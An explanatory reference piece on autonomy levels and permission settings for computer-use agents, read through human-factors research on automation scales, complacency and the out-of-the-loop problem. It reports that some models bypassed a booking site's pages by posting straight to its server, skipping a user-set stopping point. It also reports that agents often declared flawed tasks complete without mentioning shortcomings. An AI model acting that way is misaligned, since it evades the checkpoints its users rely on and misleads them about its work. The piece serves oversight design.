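# Levels of Autonomy for Computer-Use Agents and What Human Factors Research Predicts

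## What computer-use agents do and what permissions they have

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by reading a screen or web page and clicking, typing and navigating, roughly as a person would. Browser agents are computer-use agents that work inside a web browser. *Computer use is far from solved* (2026), a note from Steelman Labs, which builds such agents, reports that every major AI laboratory shipped a prototype in 2024 or 2025. By late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all offer computer-use agents. Someone has to decide whether an agent only suggests actions, asks before acting, or acts alone. Human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, has dealt with the same decision for decades in cockpits, control rooms and cars, and it predicts specific problems with each option.

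### One task, step by step

Suppose an airline cancels a passenger's morning flight. The passenger wants a seat on a later flight the same day and a refund of their seat-selection fee. They type this as an instruction, and the agent starts work.

Nearly all such agents run the same loop, which Steelman Labs describes in five steps. The software takes a screenshot, often with a text version of the page. A large language model reasons over this input. The model outputs one command, such as a click on a particular button. The software executes the command, and the loop repeats with a new screenshot. For the passenger, the first screenshot shows the airline's home page, and the command is a click on "My trips". The following screenshots show, in order, the cancelled booking, a list of later flights, a prompt to confirm, and the refund form.

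The commands are few and simple. In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), a test by a benchmarking firm, the agents had fifteen browser tools for looking, clicking, typing, scrolling and switching tabs, and one tool that runs several actions in a single call. They also had a tool called "finish", so the agent itself decides when the job is done.

Most turns of the loop, such as scrolling through a list of flights, change nothing outside the browser. A few do, but their commands look the same. "Show flights" and "Confirm change" both take a click, but clicking the second gives up the old booking. Any permission system has to identify the actions that have effects outside the browser.

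It also has to handle agents that bypass the visible page. Steelman Labs describes a benchmark task of booking a hotel suite in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 read the website's source code, found the internal address to which the site sends reservations, and posted the reservation there without using the page. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Opus model bought a train ticket the same way. According to Steel.dev, which tracks scores on that benchmark, the hotel instruction included the words "stopping before the user enters personal information". That stopping point is a step on the website, which an agent can skip by sending its requests straight to the server. A person watching the browser window for the confirmation page would not see one either.

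### The three levels on the flight task

A **suggestion-only** agent reads and proposes, and the person performs every action that changes anything. The agent compares the later flights, reports that the 14:10 has seats, and drafts the refund claim. The passenger clicks "Confirm change" and submits the claim.

Under **confirm-before-act**, the agent prepares an action and performs it only after the person approves. It selects the 14:10 and fills in the claim, but before clicking either of the two buttons, it shows the passenger what it is about to do and waits for them to choose "Allow" or "Deny".

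Under **full autonomy**, the agent acts without asking, though the person may watch, interrupt or check the result afterwards. The passenger may come back from lunch to find a new booking and a claim number, or find that the agent has done something else.

The agent might mistakenly pick the 14:10 flight on the following day. With suggestion-only, the passenger has to find the flight on the page and click it, so they have a decent chance of noticing the wrong date. With confirm-before-act, the prompt includes the date, but the mistake goes through if the passenger approves without reading it. With full autonomy, the passenger finds out from the confirmation email or at the airport.

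Autonomy levels apply to individual actions more than to whole products. Within a single task, an agent can scroll without asking, ask for approval before submitting a form, and refuse to make any payment. Formal scales of automation distinguish more levels than these three.

### Permission settings in late 2026

Anthropic offers the most explicit set of permission modes. Its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, as of August 2026, describes three, which users pick from a drop-down in the browser extension or the Claude desktop application.

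"Manually approve" is confirm-before-act, but it comes in two versions. In the older side panel, the agent writes a plan that names the websites it will use and its approach. Once the user approves the plan, the agent works independently within it and asks again only for sensitive steps or new sites. In the newer panel, called Cowork, there is no plan, and the agent asks before each action. The user can allow the action once, allow everything on that website, or deny it. The same setting therefore places a different burden on users, who make a single judgement about the whole job in the older panel and a long run of small ones in Cowork.

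In "Automatically approve" mode, a software safety check replaces the person, reviewing each action before it happens and blocking any it classes as unsafe. The agent then tries another approach or asks the user. After repeated blocks, it goes back to asking at every step. This mode is the default in the Cowork panel. The guide's examples of what the check looks for are data exfiltration (sending private data out) and prompt injection, in which text hidden in a page or document hijacks the agent. A rebooking for the wrong day is neither, so there is no obvious reason to expect the check to stop it. Anthropic advises users to watch the agent closely or switch back to manual approval when a task involves money, messages sent in their name or important files.

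In "Skip all approvals" the agent does not pause to ask and no automatic check runs.

OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of the model, mentions two protections that users of ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex normally get, a confirmation policy and "Auto-review", which can deny an action. Separate classifiers monitor the model's reasoning and actions and stop what looks unauthorised. If they pause a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review the action before it continues. For developers using OpenAI's API, the task stops. In Codex, the agent can also ask the user a question and continue with work that does not depend on the answer. If the user does not reply, the agent proceeds on what OpenAI calls sensible assumptions, but it waits on consequential decisions, so the model has to judge which decisions those are.

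Google launched computer use for Gemini on the Mac on 19 November 2026. *AI Autonomy Test as Gemini Gains Mac Control* (Cross, 2026) reports that users choose which applications the agent may enter, see a live preview of its work, can pause or stop it at any point, and get confirmation prompts before sensitive operations. File backups that the agent makes during a task expire within 24 hours or when the user enters a new prompt, so users have a rather short time to check its work afterwards. Developers who build on Google's model have more latitude. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a safety service assessed each action before execution, but developers could choose whether to require user confirmation for purchases (InfoQ, 2025).

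In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool companies use to build their own agents, an agent that needs a decision emails a designated reviewer, who types Yes or No. The task pauses until the reviewer answers, and ends if the deadline passes first. Microsoft warns in its preview documentation, from around May 2026, that customers "should not rely on" these requests "as a safety fail-safe". The model itself triggers them, so a request may not appear when a person would want one, or may appear when nobody needs one.

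| Product | Always asks before | Refuses | What the user can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome (Anthropic) | Changing permission settings, granting authorisations, entering sensitive information; on "always allow" sites, also downloading files | Purchases and other financial transactions, creating accounts, handling card or ID data, permanent deletions, changing system files, untrusted downloads, investment advice, obeying instructions found in emails or web pages | Approval of other actions, site by site or altogether; the automatic safety check |
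| ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | No list in the announcement | Advanced cybersecurity tasks such as writing proof-of-concept exploits | No user switch in the announcement |
| Gemini on the Mac (Cross) | "Sensitive operations", with no list | No list in Cross's report | Repeat requests, through "Always allow" |
| Copilot Studio (Microsoft) | Nothing guaranteed | No list in the supervision documentation | All human review, by removing every reviewer |

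If the later flight in the flight task costs more, Anthropic's restrictions prevent Claude in Chrome from paying the difference in any mode, so the passenger has to finish that step by hand. Even a user who has chosen full autonomy gets something close to suggestion-only at that point. A free rebooking could go through without a prompt. The guide describes "Skip all approvals" as a mode in which the agent never pauses to ask, but elsewhere lists actions that need explicit permission whatever the mode. Presumably the exceptions take precedence, but the guide should make that clear. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the agent also asks before accessing financial websites.

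Standing permissions deserve more suspicion than they get. Claude in Chrome and Gemini both let the user answer a prompt with some form of "always". Cross notes that in Gemini this permission carries over to later tasks, so the agent can do more over time without anyone confirming it again. A user can start at confirm-before-act and end up near full autonomy without ever choosing that level, just by selecting "always" to stop the prompts.

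Google, by contrast, plans tighter limits on agents in its Chrome browser. *Google le pone correa a los agentes IA de Chrome* (Qué!, November 2026) reports a proposal for restricted sessions in which agents would need authorisation before they navigate, click or run scripts. If that means a prompt for every click, users will probably stop reading them. If one authorisation covers a site or a whole session, the system would be closer to the plan approval in Anthropic's older panel.

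### How reliable the agents are

Computer-use agents are very good at short tasks. Artificial Analysis gave agents 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, with only screenshots to work from, and the three best models (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5) each scored 98%. The firm abandoned its plan to publish a benchmark because it could not find fair ways to make the tasks hard enough to separate the leading models. On OSWorld-Verified, an older test of short desktop tasks, R&D World (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 85.0% in June.

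The main test of long tasks is OSWorld 2.0, also written OSWorld-V2. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *OSWorld2.0* because existing benchmarks missed the length and complexity of real computer work. Its 108 tasks, which include a reimbursement claim and a visa application, run across desktop programs and 31 imitation websites. A skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours per task, according to Epoch AI. Agents take more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the original OSWorld. Each task has about 27 graded checkpoints. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints that the agent passes, while the full-completion score counts only the tasks in which it passes all of them.

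In July 2026, when the best full-completion score was 20.6%, Steelman Labs concluded that doing the work oneself was easier. By early December, the best score had risen to 44.33%, achieved by Claude Opus 5 with a partial score of 77.67%, according to the leaderboard in *OSWorld 2.0* by Snorkel AI, which helped build the test. The leaderboard also lists a score of 31.43% for Claude Opus 5 at the same effort setting, and doesn't explain the gap. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 is second at 39.25%, though Steel.dev lists 32.0% from Meta's own run. The best agents therefore complete roughly 30% to 45% of these tasks.

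Newer models are harder to compare because their makers change the test conditions. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of the tasks in full, but Steel.dev warns that Anthropic modified both the tasks and the grading for that run. OpenAI reports only a partial score for GPT-6 Astra, 72.6% on the tasks that work without internet access. Google's 69.2% for Gemini 4 Argon is also a partial score on the offline tasks, and it is the best of three runs.

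The latest models score in a similar range on other tests of long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam V1.1, a set of professional workflows, Snorkel AI lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9%. On AutomationBench, which covers business processes, Anthropic reports 53.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 51.4% for Fable 5.2, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026).

An agent that passes 78% of the checkpoints but completes only 44% of the tasks leaves a lot of work nearly right, which is uncomfortable for the person supervising it. For example, it might book a seat but leave the refund form in draft.

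The remaining failures are often hard to notice. The abstract of *OSWorld2.0* reports that agents now seldom fail at clicking or coding. Instead, they lose track of constraints, miss information that arrives midway, skip verification, and guess when they should ask the user, even though the test provides a simulated user to ask. In the office tasks, misread values on the screen accounted for 48% to 100% of the points lost by each of the seven models that Artificial Analysis audited. Artificial Analysis also found that in 349 of the 400 attempts that agents finished with some points lost, the agent declared the job complete and mentioned no shortcoming. Running the task again is also a weak check, because for four of the models, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items that the model got wrong every time.

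The companies report large improvements in avoiding harmful actions, which are a separate problem from unfinished work. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the model as much less likely than its recent predecessors to take hard-to-reverse actions or overstep the boundaries it has been given. On OpenAI's internal safety benchmark for computer use, where lower is better, GPT-6 Astra scored 2.4% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.0%. Turning on Auto-review, an automatic reviewer, lowered the scores to 1.8% and 4.3% respectively, a much larger improvement for the older model.

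### Why research on pilots bears on office software

Supervising an agent that is usually right, but reports success even when it is wrong, is a kind of job that human factors researchers know well. They use four terms to describe what tends to happen in it.

*Situation awareness* is a person's understanding of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. A passenger who has an agent rebook a flight knows only what the agent reported, so they may not know which flights were full or why the 14:10 was the best option, as they would if they had rebooked by hand.

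The *out-of-the-loop problem* is the reduced ability to notice and correct a failure in work that a machine has been doing.

*Automation complacency* means checking a machine less than its error rate warrants because it usually works.

*Automation bias* means relying on a machine's advice, or its lack of warnings, instead of checking for oneself. For example, a passenger might assume that a refund claim went through because the agent gave no warning.

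All of these apply outside aviation too. A pilot using autopilot, an operator monitoring a plant's control panel and an office worker using an agent must all stay ready to catch rare errors in work they are no longer doing. The reviewer in TechRadar's *I tried the new Claude in Chrome extension* had this problem during ordinary browsing, writing that without watching the whole time, "I might not even know I've been logged into an ..."

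Office work ought to be more forgiving than flying, because a pilot may have seconds to respond, while a wrong booking can often wait an hour and a draft can wait a week. But pilots train for automation failures and have instruments designed to show what the automation is doing. Office workers typically have no such training, and have a preview window and a chat log. Pilots also have to stay in their seats, whereas Gemini on the Mac runs in a background window, which leaves its user free to do something else.

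## Scales of automation applied to computer-use agents

The three levels on the flight task are a coarse version of the rankings engineers have used since 1978, which order machines by how much they decide and do without a person. Researchers who test how pilots or plant operators work with automated systems usually describe their experiments using one of these rankings. Applying those experiments to a computer-use agent therefore requires first working out where the agent ranks.

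### Ten levels for an undersea robot

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles from a distance, in particular their mechanical arms and sensors. Computers of the time could already run short routines. An operator could record the movements for unscrewing a nut, press a button to make the arm repeat them, and grab the control stick if something went wrong. Control therefore passed back and forth many times in a single job, and Sheridan and Verplank described ten ways of dividing it. In the version that later researchers usually quote, they run roughly as follows:

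1. The computer gives no help. The person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
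8. The computer acts, and tells the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts, and decides whether to tell the person.
10. The computer decides everything and ignores the person.

If the person doesn't respond, the computer takes no action at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. Current agents differ in the same way. Microsoft's Copilot Studio ends the task when the reviewer misses the deadline, which is level 5. OpenAI's Codex continues on its own assumptions when the user leaves a minor question unanswered, which is close to level 6.

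Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person is told afterwards, and computer-use agents are hard to place among them. They normally finish with a message about what they did, which looks like level 7, but the model writes that message, and agents in Artificial Analysis' office test usually left out their shortcomings. For a person who relies on such messages, the agent is effectively at level 9. A true level 7 would require a record that does not depend on the model, such as a log of every form the browser submitted.

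Sheridan and Verplank's original wording differs from the later version at both ends of the scale. At their level 1, the person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. At their level 10, the computer also decides whether to do the job at all. The later version omits both details, though some of the scales for AI agents need them.

### Four stages of work

The ten levels mostly describe deciding and acting, and leave out who collected the information behind the decision. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) filled this gap by dividing work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A designer can set a separate level for each stage.

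In medicine, for example, a monitor can flag abnormal symptoms, software can combine them into a diagnosis, more software can recommend a treatment, and a pump can deliver the drug. A hospital can automate the diagnosis completely and leave the choice of treatment to a physician, or it can have a physician's diagnosis trigger an automatic choice of treatment.

Stages matter for computer-use agents because an agent can gather information fully automatically without having any authority to act on it. In the flight task, a suggestion-only agent may open the booking, read the cancellation notice, look through every later flight and find the rules on seat fees without the passenger touching the keyboard, but it cannot change the booking. On the ten-level scale it sits at level 4, the same as an airline pop-up that recommends a flight. However, a passenger who gets the pop-up probably still reads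 the list of flights, while one who uses the agent may never see it.

The following table takes the whole task through the four stages.

| Stage | In the flight task | Suggestion-only | Confirm-before-act | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Read the cancelled booking, the later flights and the refund rules | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Analysing it | Compare seats and arrival times; check whether the seat fee is refundable | Agent | Agent | Agent |
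| Choosing an action | Pick a flight; decide to claim the fee | Agent proposes, passenger decides | Agent proposes, passenger allows or denies | Agent |
| Carrying it out | Click "Confirm change"; submit the claim | Passenger | Agent, after approval | Agent |

The first two rows are the same at every level. If the agent overlooks a 12:30 flight because it didn't scroll far enough down the list, the passenger won't hear about it under either suggestion-only or full autonomy. This is a problem because current agents often misread the screen. A more cautious level gives the passenger a say over the last two stages but doesn't by itself improve the first two. To catch the missed flight, the passenger would have to check the list themselves.

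Computer-use agents also differ from the systems that the four-stage model originally described. Unlike an altimeter, an agent collects information by clicking and typing. A click on "Show flights" is therefore an action when viewed as a single step, but information gathering when viewed as part of the whole task. Most of these clicks are harmless, but opening a message can mark it as read, and typing a passport number into a search form gives the website the number before anyone has chosen a flight. Designers of a permission system that lets an agent gather information freely have to decide which steps count as gathering.

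### Degree of automation as an ordering

Describing a system by stages is better than giving it one overall level, but it makes systems harder to compare because each now has four levels. Researchers use the concept of *degree of automation* to make a single comparison again. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk at NASA, Wickens (2021) explains it with a cockpit aid that helps pilots avoid collisions. At the early stage, assessing the situation, an aid with a low level of automation displays all nearby aircraft, while one with a high level displays only the aircraft most likely to be a threat. At the later stage, deciding what to do, an aid with a low level offers options such as climbing or turning left, while one with a high level tells the pilot to climb and sometimes carries out the climb itself.

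The degree of automation rises with a higher level at the same stage, a later stage at the same level, or an increase in both. These rules put systems in order but don't measure how much more automated one is than another.

For computer-use agents it helps to write a system as four numbers, one per stage, where 0 means that the person does the work, 1 means that person and machine share it, and 2 means that the machine does it alone. The flight task then gives:

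- suggestion-only: (2, 2, 1, 0)
- confirm-before-act: (2, 2, 1, 1)
- full autonomy: (2, 2, 2, 2)

From each level to the next, no number falls and at least one rises, so the three levels stay in the same order however the stages are weighted.

Ranking two systems by overall automation stops being safe when one has a high level at an early stage and the other has a low level at a late stage. Suppose one agent reads all the flights, hides the unsuitable ones and recommends the 14:10, but cannot click anything. Another agent shows the airline's full list, waits for the passenger to pick a flight, then fills in the forms and clicks "Confirm change" after the passenger approves. The first agent scores (2, 2, 1, 0) and the second (1, 0, 0, 1). These scores are only ranks, so their sums, 5 and 2, are meaningless and can't show that the first agent is more automated. A meaningful total would require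 a way to weigh filtering a list against clicking a button, which nobody has.

The first agent is suggestion-only and the second is confirm-before-act, but the passenger with the second, "more autonomous" agent has read all the flights and chosen one. A comparison between permission settings isolates the effect of the setting only when the agent does the same reading, analysis and recommending under each.

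### What agent scales take from cars

Levels of automation are best known from cars. The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) defines six levels in its J3016 standard, which *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises. At level 0 the driver does all the driving. At level 1 the car has a single assistance system, and at level 2 it combines several, but the driver must stay engaged. A level 3 car handles all the driving under certain conditions while the driver remains ready to take control. A level 4 car needs no driver under specific conditions, and a level 5 car needs none anywhere.

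These levels appeal to people who write rules for AI. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, cites J3016 as an example of how a scale can anchor regulation and industry practice in a safety-critical field. The levels also come with a statement of the conditions under which they apply, which Sheridan and Verplank's levels lack. A computer-use agent could be limited in a similar way, for example to one airline's website.

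A single automation level is much less informative for a computer-use agent than for a car, because driving is one task, while an agent may do tasks as different as rebooking a flight and deleting files. J3016 also has no level for a machine that prepares an action and waits for permission, because traffic seldom leaves time for that. Computer tasks usually leave plenty of time, but a scale copied closely from J3016 will tend to omit confirmation before acting, which is one of the main settings that companies sell.

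### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. They treat this as a decision separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a program that can only do arithmetic has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching.

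The examples differ only in the user's role. The model, its tools and the desktop computer stay the same, and in each example the user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

- **L1, operator.** The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises pages on request and completes lines of code.
- **L2, collaborator.** The two agree on a plan and split the work. The user can edit what the agent produces and take over at any time.
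- **L3, consultant.** The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user for expertise and preferences. The user can request changes but may have no way of taking over.
- **L4, approver.** The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a consequential action signed off. It picks a format for the final document by itself and asks the user to confirm it.
- **L5, observer.** The user can read a log and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

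Feng and colleagues point out that an L4 agent carries risks similar to those of an L5 agent if it needs only a simple approval from the user to continue. Several AI companies' safety frameworks, however, set risk thresholds by what an agent can do on its own, for example whether it can earn money. Under such thresholds, an L5 agent that earns money would count as more dangerous than an L4 agent that stops for permission.

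Similarly, in the flight task, a passenger who clicks "Allow" without reading the date gets the same wrong booking as under full autonomy, so the prompt's value depends on how often people catch the mistake. Feng and colleagues list rubber-stamping as an open problem at L4 but don't estimate how common it is.

Risk schemes that build on the five roles have the same problem. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts them and calls for more rigorous controls at higher levels. If L4 requires lighter controls than L5, a company could move its agent down a level by adding a prompt that nobody reads. It would be better to require evidence that reviewers stop wrong actions before assigning the lower level.

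Feng and colleagues also propose a test for measuring autonomy, but it mixes up permission and ability, which the definition was supposed to keep apart. An agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it falls short of a required score, a user stands by to approve or reject its actions, then to answer questions, and so on until the agent reaches the score. The agent's level depends on the least user involvement it needs to get there. But an agent can fail the unaided run because its developer made it wait for approval or because it isn't good enough to finish, and the test assigns a lower level either way.

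### Scales based on what the agent can do

*OS-MAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a scale specifically for computer use, modeled on SAE's levels, and a benchmark of 416 tasks in 15 desktop applications. A level 1 agent, or "reactive executor", performs single operations that the user dictates, such as one click. A level 2 agent plans and carries out a task when everything goes as expected. A level 3 agent also handles unexpected events, such as a changed page. A level 4 agent breaks a large goal into parts and coordinates them across several applications. A level 5 agent, the "proactive companion", notices what the user needs and starts helping without an instruction.

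These levels measure ability. Chen and colleagues sorted the tasks by how much they demand of an agent, with 25 at level 1, 234 at level 2, 115 at level 3, 42 at level 4 and none at level 5. In 2025 the best agent completed 11.4% of the tasks overall and almost none of the hardest. The scale is now more useful than the scores, which are only of historical interest because today's best agents complete a far larger share of much longer tasks.

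A high OS-MAP level does not mean that an agent may act without approval. Chen and colleagues describe level 3 as the point from which the user no longer has to monitor the agent, but a company can still make a level 4 agent ask before every click. A proactive companion, at the top of the scale, might see an airline's cancellation email at six in the morning, compare the later flights and have a recommendation ready when the passenger wakes up, yet be allowed only to make suggestions. It is proactive because it started the job itself, a detail that was in Sheridan and Verplank's original level 10 but that later versions dropped. The reactive executor roughly matches their original level 1, where the person decides everything and the computer carries it out.

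Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt SAE's levels to all kinds of AI agents. At A.0, the system can act only as its principal (the person or organisation it works for) dictates. At A.1, it automates one task but is otherwise directly overseen. At A.2, it handles a range of tasks, but the principal must be ready to take control at any moment. At A.3, it does most tasks independently but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. At A.4, it can work without oversight, but only in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it performs all tasks without oversight.

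A.3 is the closest match to confirm-before-act, but not a very good one, because each step up this scale changes both the number of tasks the system can do and how closely somebody watches it. An agent that could do all of a person's office work but asks before every click belongs near the top of the scale because of the tasks it can do, and near the bottom because it is watched so closely.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do separate autonomy from three other dimensions: the complexity of the agent's goals, its generality and its *efficacy*, meaning how much it can change in the world. In their example, an AI financial adviser that executes trades has more efficacy than one that only recommends them. They rate efficacy from E.0 to E.5 by combining the size of an agent's effects with its environment, which can be simulated, "mediated" (the agent affects the world only through people) or physical.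 An agent with limited effects rates E.2 in a mediated environment and E.3 in a physical one.

A suggestion-only agent clearly operates in a mediated environment, since the passenger makes every change. An agent that clicks "Confirm change" itself doesn't fit the mediated category, because no human stands between it and the airline, or the physical one, because it doesn't handle physical objects. But its effects are lasting and hard to reset, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say of physical environments, so it should probably get the higher rating. On their scheme, a user who switches from suggestion-only to full autonomy would increase both the agent's autonomy and its efficacy. They regard full autonomy (A.5) as undesirable unless the system's efficacy is wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited and its alignment is robust. A computer-use agent with access to someone's accounts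 does not meet the first condition.

New scales keep appearing. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, also extends the car levels to AI, and puts a grammar checker at L1, "support", because it changes nothing until the user approves. Mirsky notes that modern checkers often correct errors without asking, but still places them at L1. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, an automatic correction would be at level 7 or above. Scales also use the same names for different roles. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, survey ways of measuring what agents do. One scale they cover uses "consultant" and "collaborator" for the AI, while Feng and colleagues use them for the human. Lassiter and Bent also cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which people using agents were unsure about their own role, and some misunderstood when they had to take over.

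A "level 4 agent" could be one that recommends but never acts (Sheridan and Verplank), one that can coordinate work across applications (OS-MAP), or one that acts alone but asks for sign-off on important steps (Feng and colleagues). Sheridan and Verplank's levels fit permissions best because they describe who has the final say over a decision. Feng and colleagues' levels describe the job a developer leaves to the user, OS-MAP's describe ability, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's combine ability with oversight.

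### Where the three levels fit

| Level in this reference | Sheridan and Verplank | Feng and colleagues | Why the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion-only | 2 to 4 | L1 (operator), but up to L3 (consultant) | An agent that plans its own research can reach L3 without any power to act |
| Confirm-before-act | 5 | Usually L4 (approver), but possible from L1 upwards | Approval before actions is a required control at L1 too |
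| Full autonomy | 6 to 9 | L5 (observer), or L4 if the agent stops when stuck | At L5 the person has only a log and an off-switch, while most office agents also accept corrections |

The table omits Sheridan and Verplank's level 1 because it involves no agent. It also omits level 10, at which the computer ignores the human, because users can interrupt these agents. Level 6 counts as full autonomy because the agent needs no approval, though a user who watches closely during the veto period has nearly as much control as at level 5.

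The Feng column is untidy because the five roles depend heavily on who makes the plan. Feng and colleagues place Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that reads websites and writes a report, at L3, and Operator, OpenAI's early browser agent, at L2, even though Operator could click and type on live websites. L2 requires that the user be able to take control, which Operator allowed. A ranking by what each agent may change should put Operator above Deep Research.

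*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) addresses the same difficulty by relating each of its five levels to a range on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and it calls the ranges indicative. This is sensible because a single number would imply too much precision.

### Where the mapping breaks

Each level in the table applies to a single decision, and a session contains many. For example, a passenger might use an agent with prompts switched on, having once chosen "always allow" for the airline's refund page. The agent scrolls through the flights without asking, which is level 7 or 8. It asks before clicking "Confirm change", which is level 5. The new flight costs £40 more and the agent refuses to make payments, so the passenger pays by hand, which is level 4 at most. The agent then submits the refund claim under the standing permission, which is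 level 7.

A list of actions with a level for each describes this session better than any single number. An average is meaningless for the same reason the earlier sums were. The highest level is misleading because it applies to scrolling, which hurts nobody when done without permission. If one label is required, the most useful is the level of the most consequential action, which here is 5 for the rebooking.

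Plan approval, as in Claude in Chrome's older panel, causes a related problem because it is level 5 for the plan and level 7 for most of the steps. The passenger has approved the 14:10 flight only if the plan named it, rather than just saying "rebook to a later flight".

A single click can also contain several decisions. Clicking "Confirm change" accepts a new flight and date and gives up the old booking. It may also accept new fare conditions, a worse seat and a pre-ticked box for travel insurance, and it could end the passenger's right to a refund of the whole ticket. If the agent's prompt shows only "Change to 14:10 flight, no extra cost", the passenger has approved the flight at level 5. The agent has decided everything else on the page at level 7 or higher, though the passenger may believe they approved all of it.

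This is the most serious failure of the mapping, because it affects the setting that people choose in order to stay in control. Sheridan and Verplank's scale applies to decisions that both the person and the computer have identified. An airline's web page can combine several decisions in one button, in whatever way suits the airline. Designers of approval prompts therefore have to list what the button commits the person to, rather than only ask before every click.

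The older scales include only two parties, a person and a computer, but several agents now have an automatic reviewer that can block an action. Agents with and without such a reviewer are both rated level 7 because they act without asking the person, although their risks may be very different.

### Objections to a single ladder

Human factors researchers described some of these problems long before computer-use agents existed, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013). Two of the myths are directly about scales: that autonomy is one-dimensional, and that it comes in clearly separated levels. The other five are that autonomy is a "widget", that autonomous systems are fully autonomous, that full autonomy removes the need to work with people, that more autonomous machines simply replace humans, and that full autonomy is possible and always desirable.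 A drop-down menu that offers autonomy as a setting is an example of the widget myth.

Bradshaw and colleagues dispute that autonomy is a single dimension. They distinguish *self-sufficiency*, the ability to manage without help, from *self-directedness*, freedom from outside control. An expert agent that has to ask before each step is self-sufficient but not self-directed. The more worrying case is an unreliable agent with every approval prompt switched off, because it is free to act without being able to manage alone. OS-MAP measures something like self-sufficiency, while permission settings control self-directedness, so anyone choosing a setting needs to know both how capable the agent is without help and how much freedom the setting gives it.

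Bradshaw and colleagues wrote their article in response to the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by advisers to the US Department of Defense. The Board wanted the military to use more autonomy and recommended that it stop describing autonomy in levels. A mission involves many functions at once, only some of which need a human, so a level for the whole system is little use to a designer. According to FAS's *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*, the Board used "autonomy" to mean the automation of a particular function within programmed limits, which is similar to setting permissions separately for each action.

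The Board proposed a framework with three facets to replace levels. Bornstein's *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (2015) summarises one facet, the "cognitive echelon", as scope of control. A drone's operator and its mission commander are both in charge of the drone, but they control different things. Office agents have echelons too. An employee might let an agent book travel without asking, while the employer's system holds any fare above £500 for a manager. The agent is then fully autonomous for the employee but confirm-before-act for the manager.

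Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist known for his work on interface design, raises a different objection, that a single ladder implies every increase in automation must reduce human control. He puts control and automation on separate axes and argues that good designs can score high on both. For example, a digital camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer can still preview the picture, override the settings and shoot again.

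This is a fair criticism of the usual definition of level of automation, which combines how much of a function the machine performs with how much say the person keeps. It also suggests improvements that a ladder would not show. If an airline lets customers undo a change for free within 24 hours, a passenger with a fully autonomous agent gains a lot of control without the agent having to ask anything. The argument is weaker for irreversible actions, because the person either gets to decide beforehand or doesn't, and a ladder describes that choice quite accurately.

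### What a coarse ordering is still good for

These objections are strongest against using levels to describe a whole product or as a roadmap for designers. Predicting whether people will notice fewer errors under one setting than under another only requires ordering the two settings for the same action on the same task. The four-number profiles showed that the three levels can be ordered this way. Wickens reports that experiments comparing such pairs broadly support the expected pattern, in which more automation helps more when it works and hurts more when it fails.

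Some researchers doubt that even this much carries over to real workplaces. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* that opened with North Carolina State University researcher David Kaber's critique of types-and-levels frameworks. In a response to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the field should move away from constrained, artificial situations. If they are right, knowing which of two settings ranks higher on a scale could fail to predict which one leads to more missed errors, because training, time pressure or screen layout matters more.

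How far this worry applies depends on the job. Rebooking one flight with one agent is fairly similar to a laboratory task, because it has a single goal, a few decisions and a result that is plainly right or wrong. A long visa application that runs across several programs is much more like the complex systems Jamieson and Skraaning have in mind, so predictions from the ordering deserve less confidence there.

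## The out-of-the-loop problem and the evidence for it

Ranking permission settings is useful only if the higher ones have a predictable drawback. The best-known candidate is the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people get worse at catching failures in work they have handed over. The idea is plausible, but the experiments behind it are fewer and more disputed than its reputation suggests.

### How a person falls out of the loop

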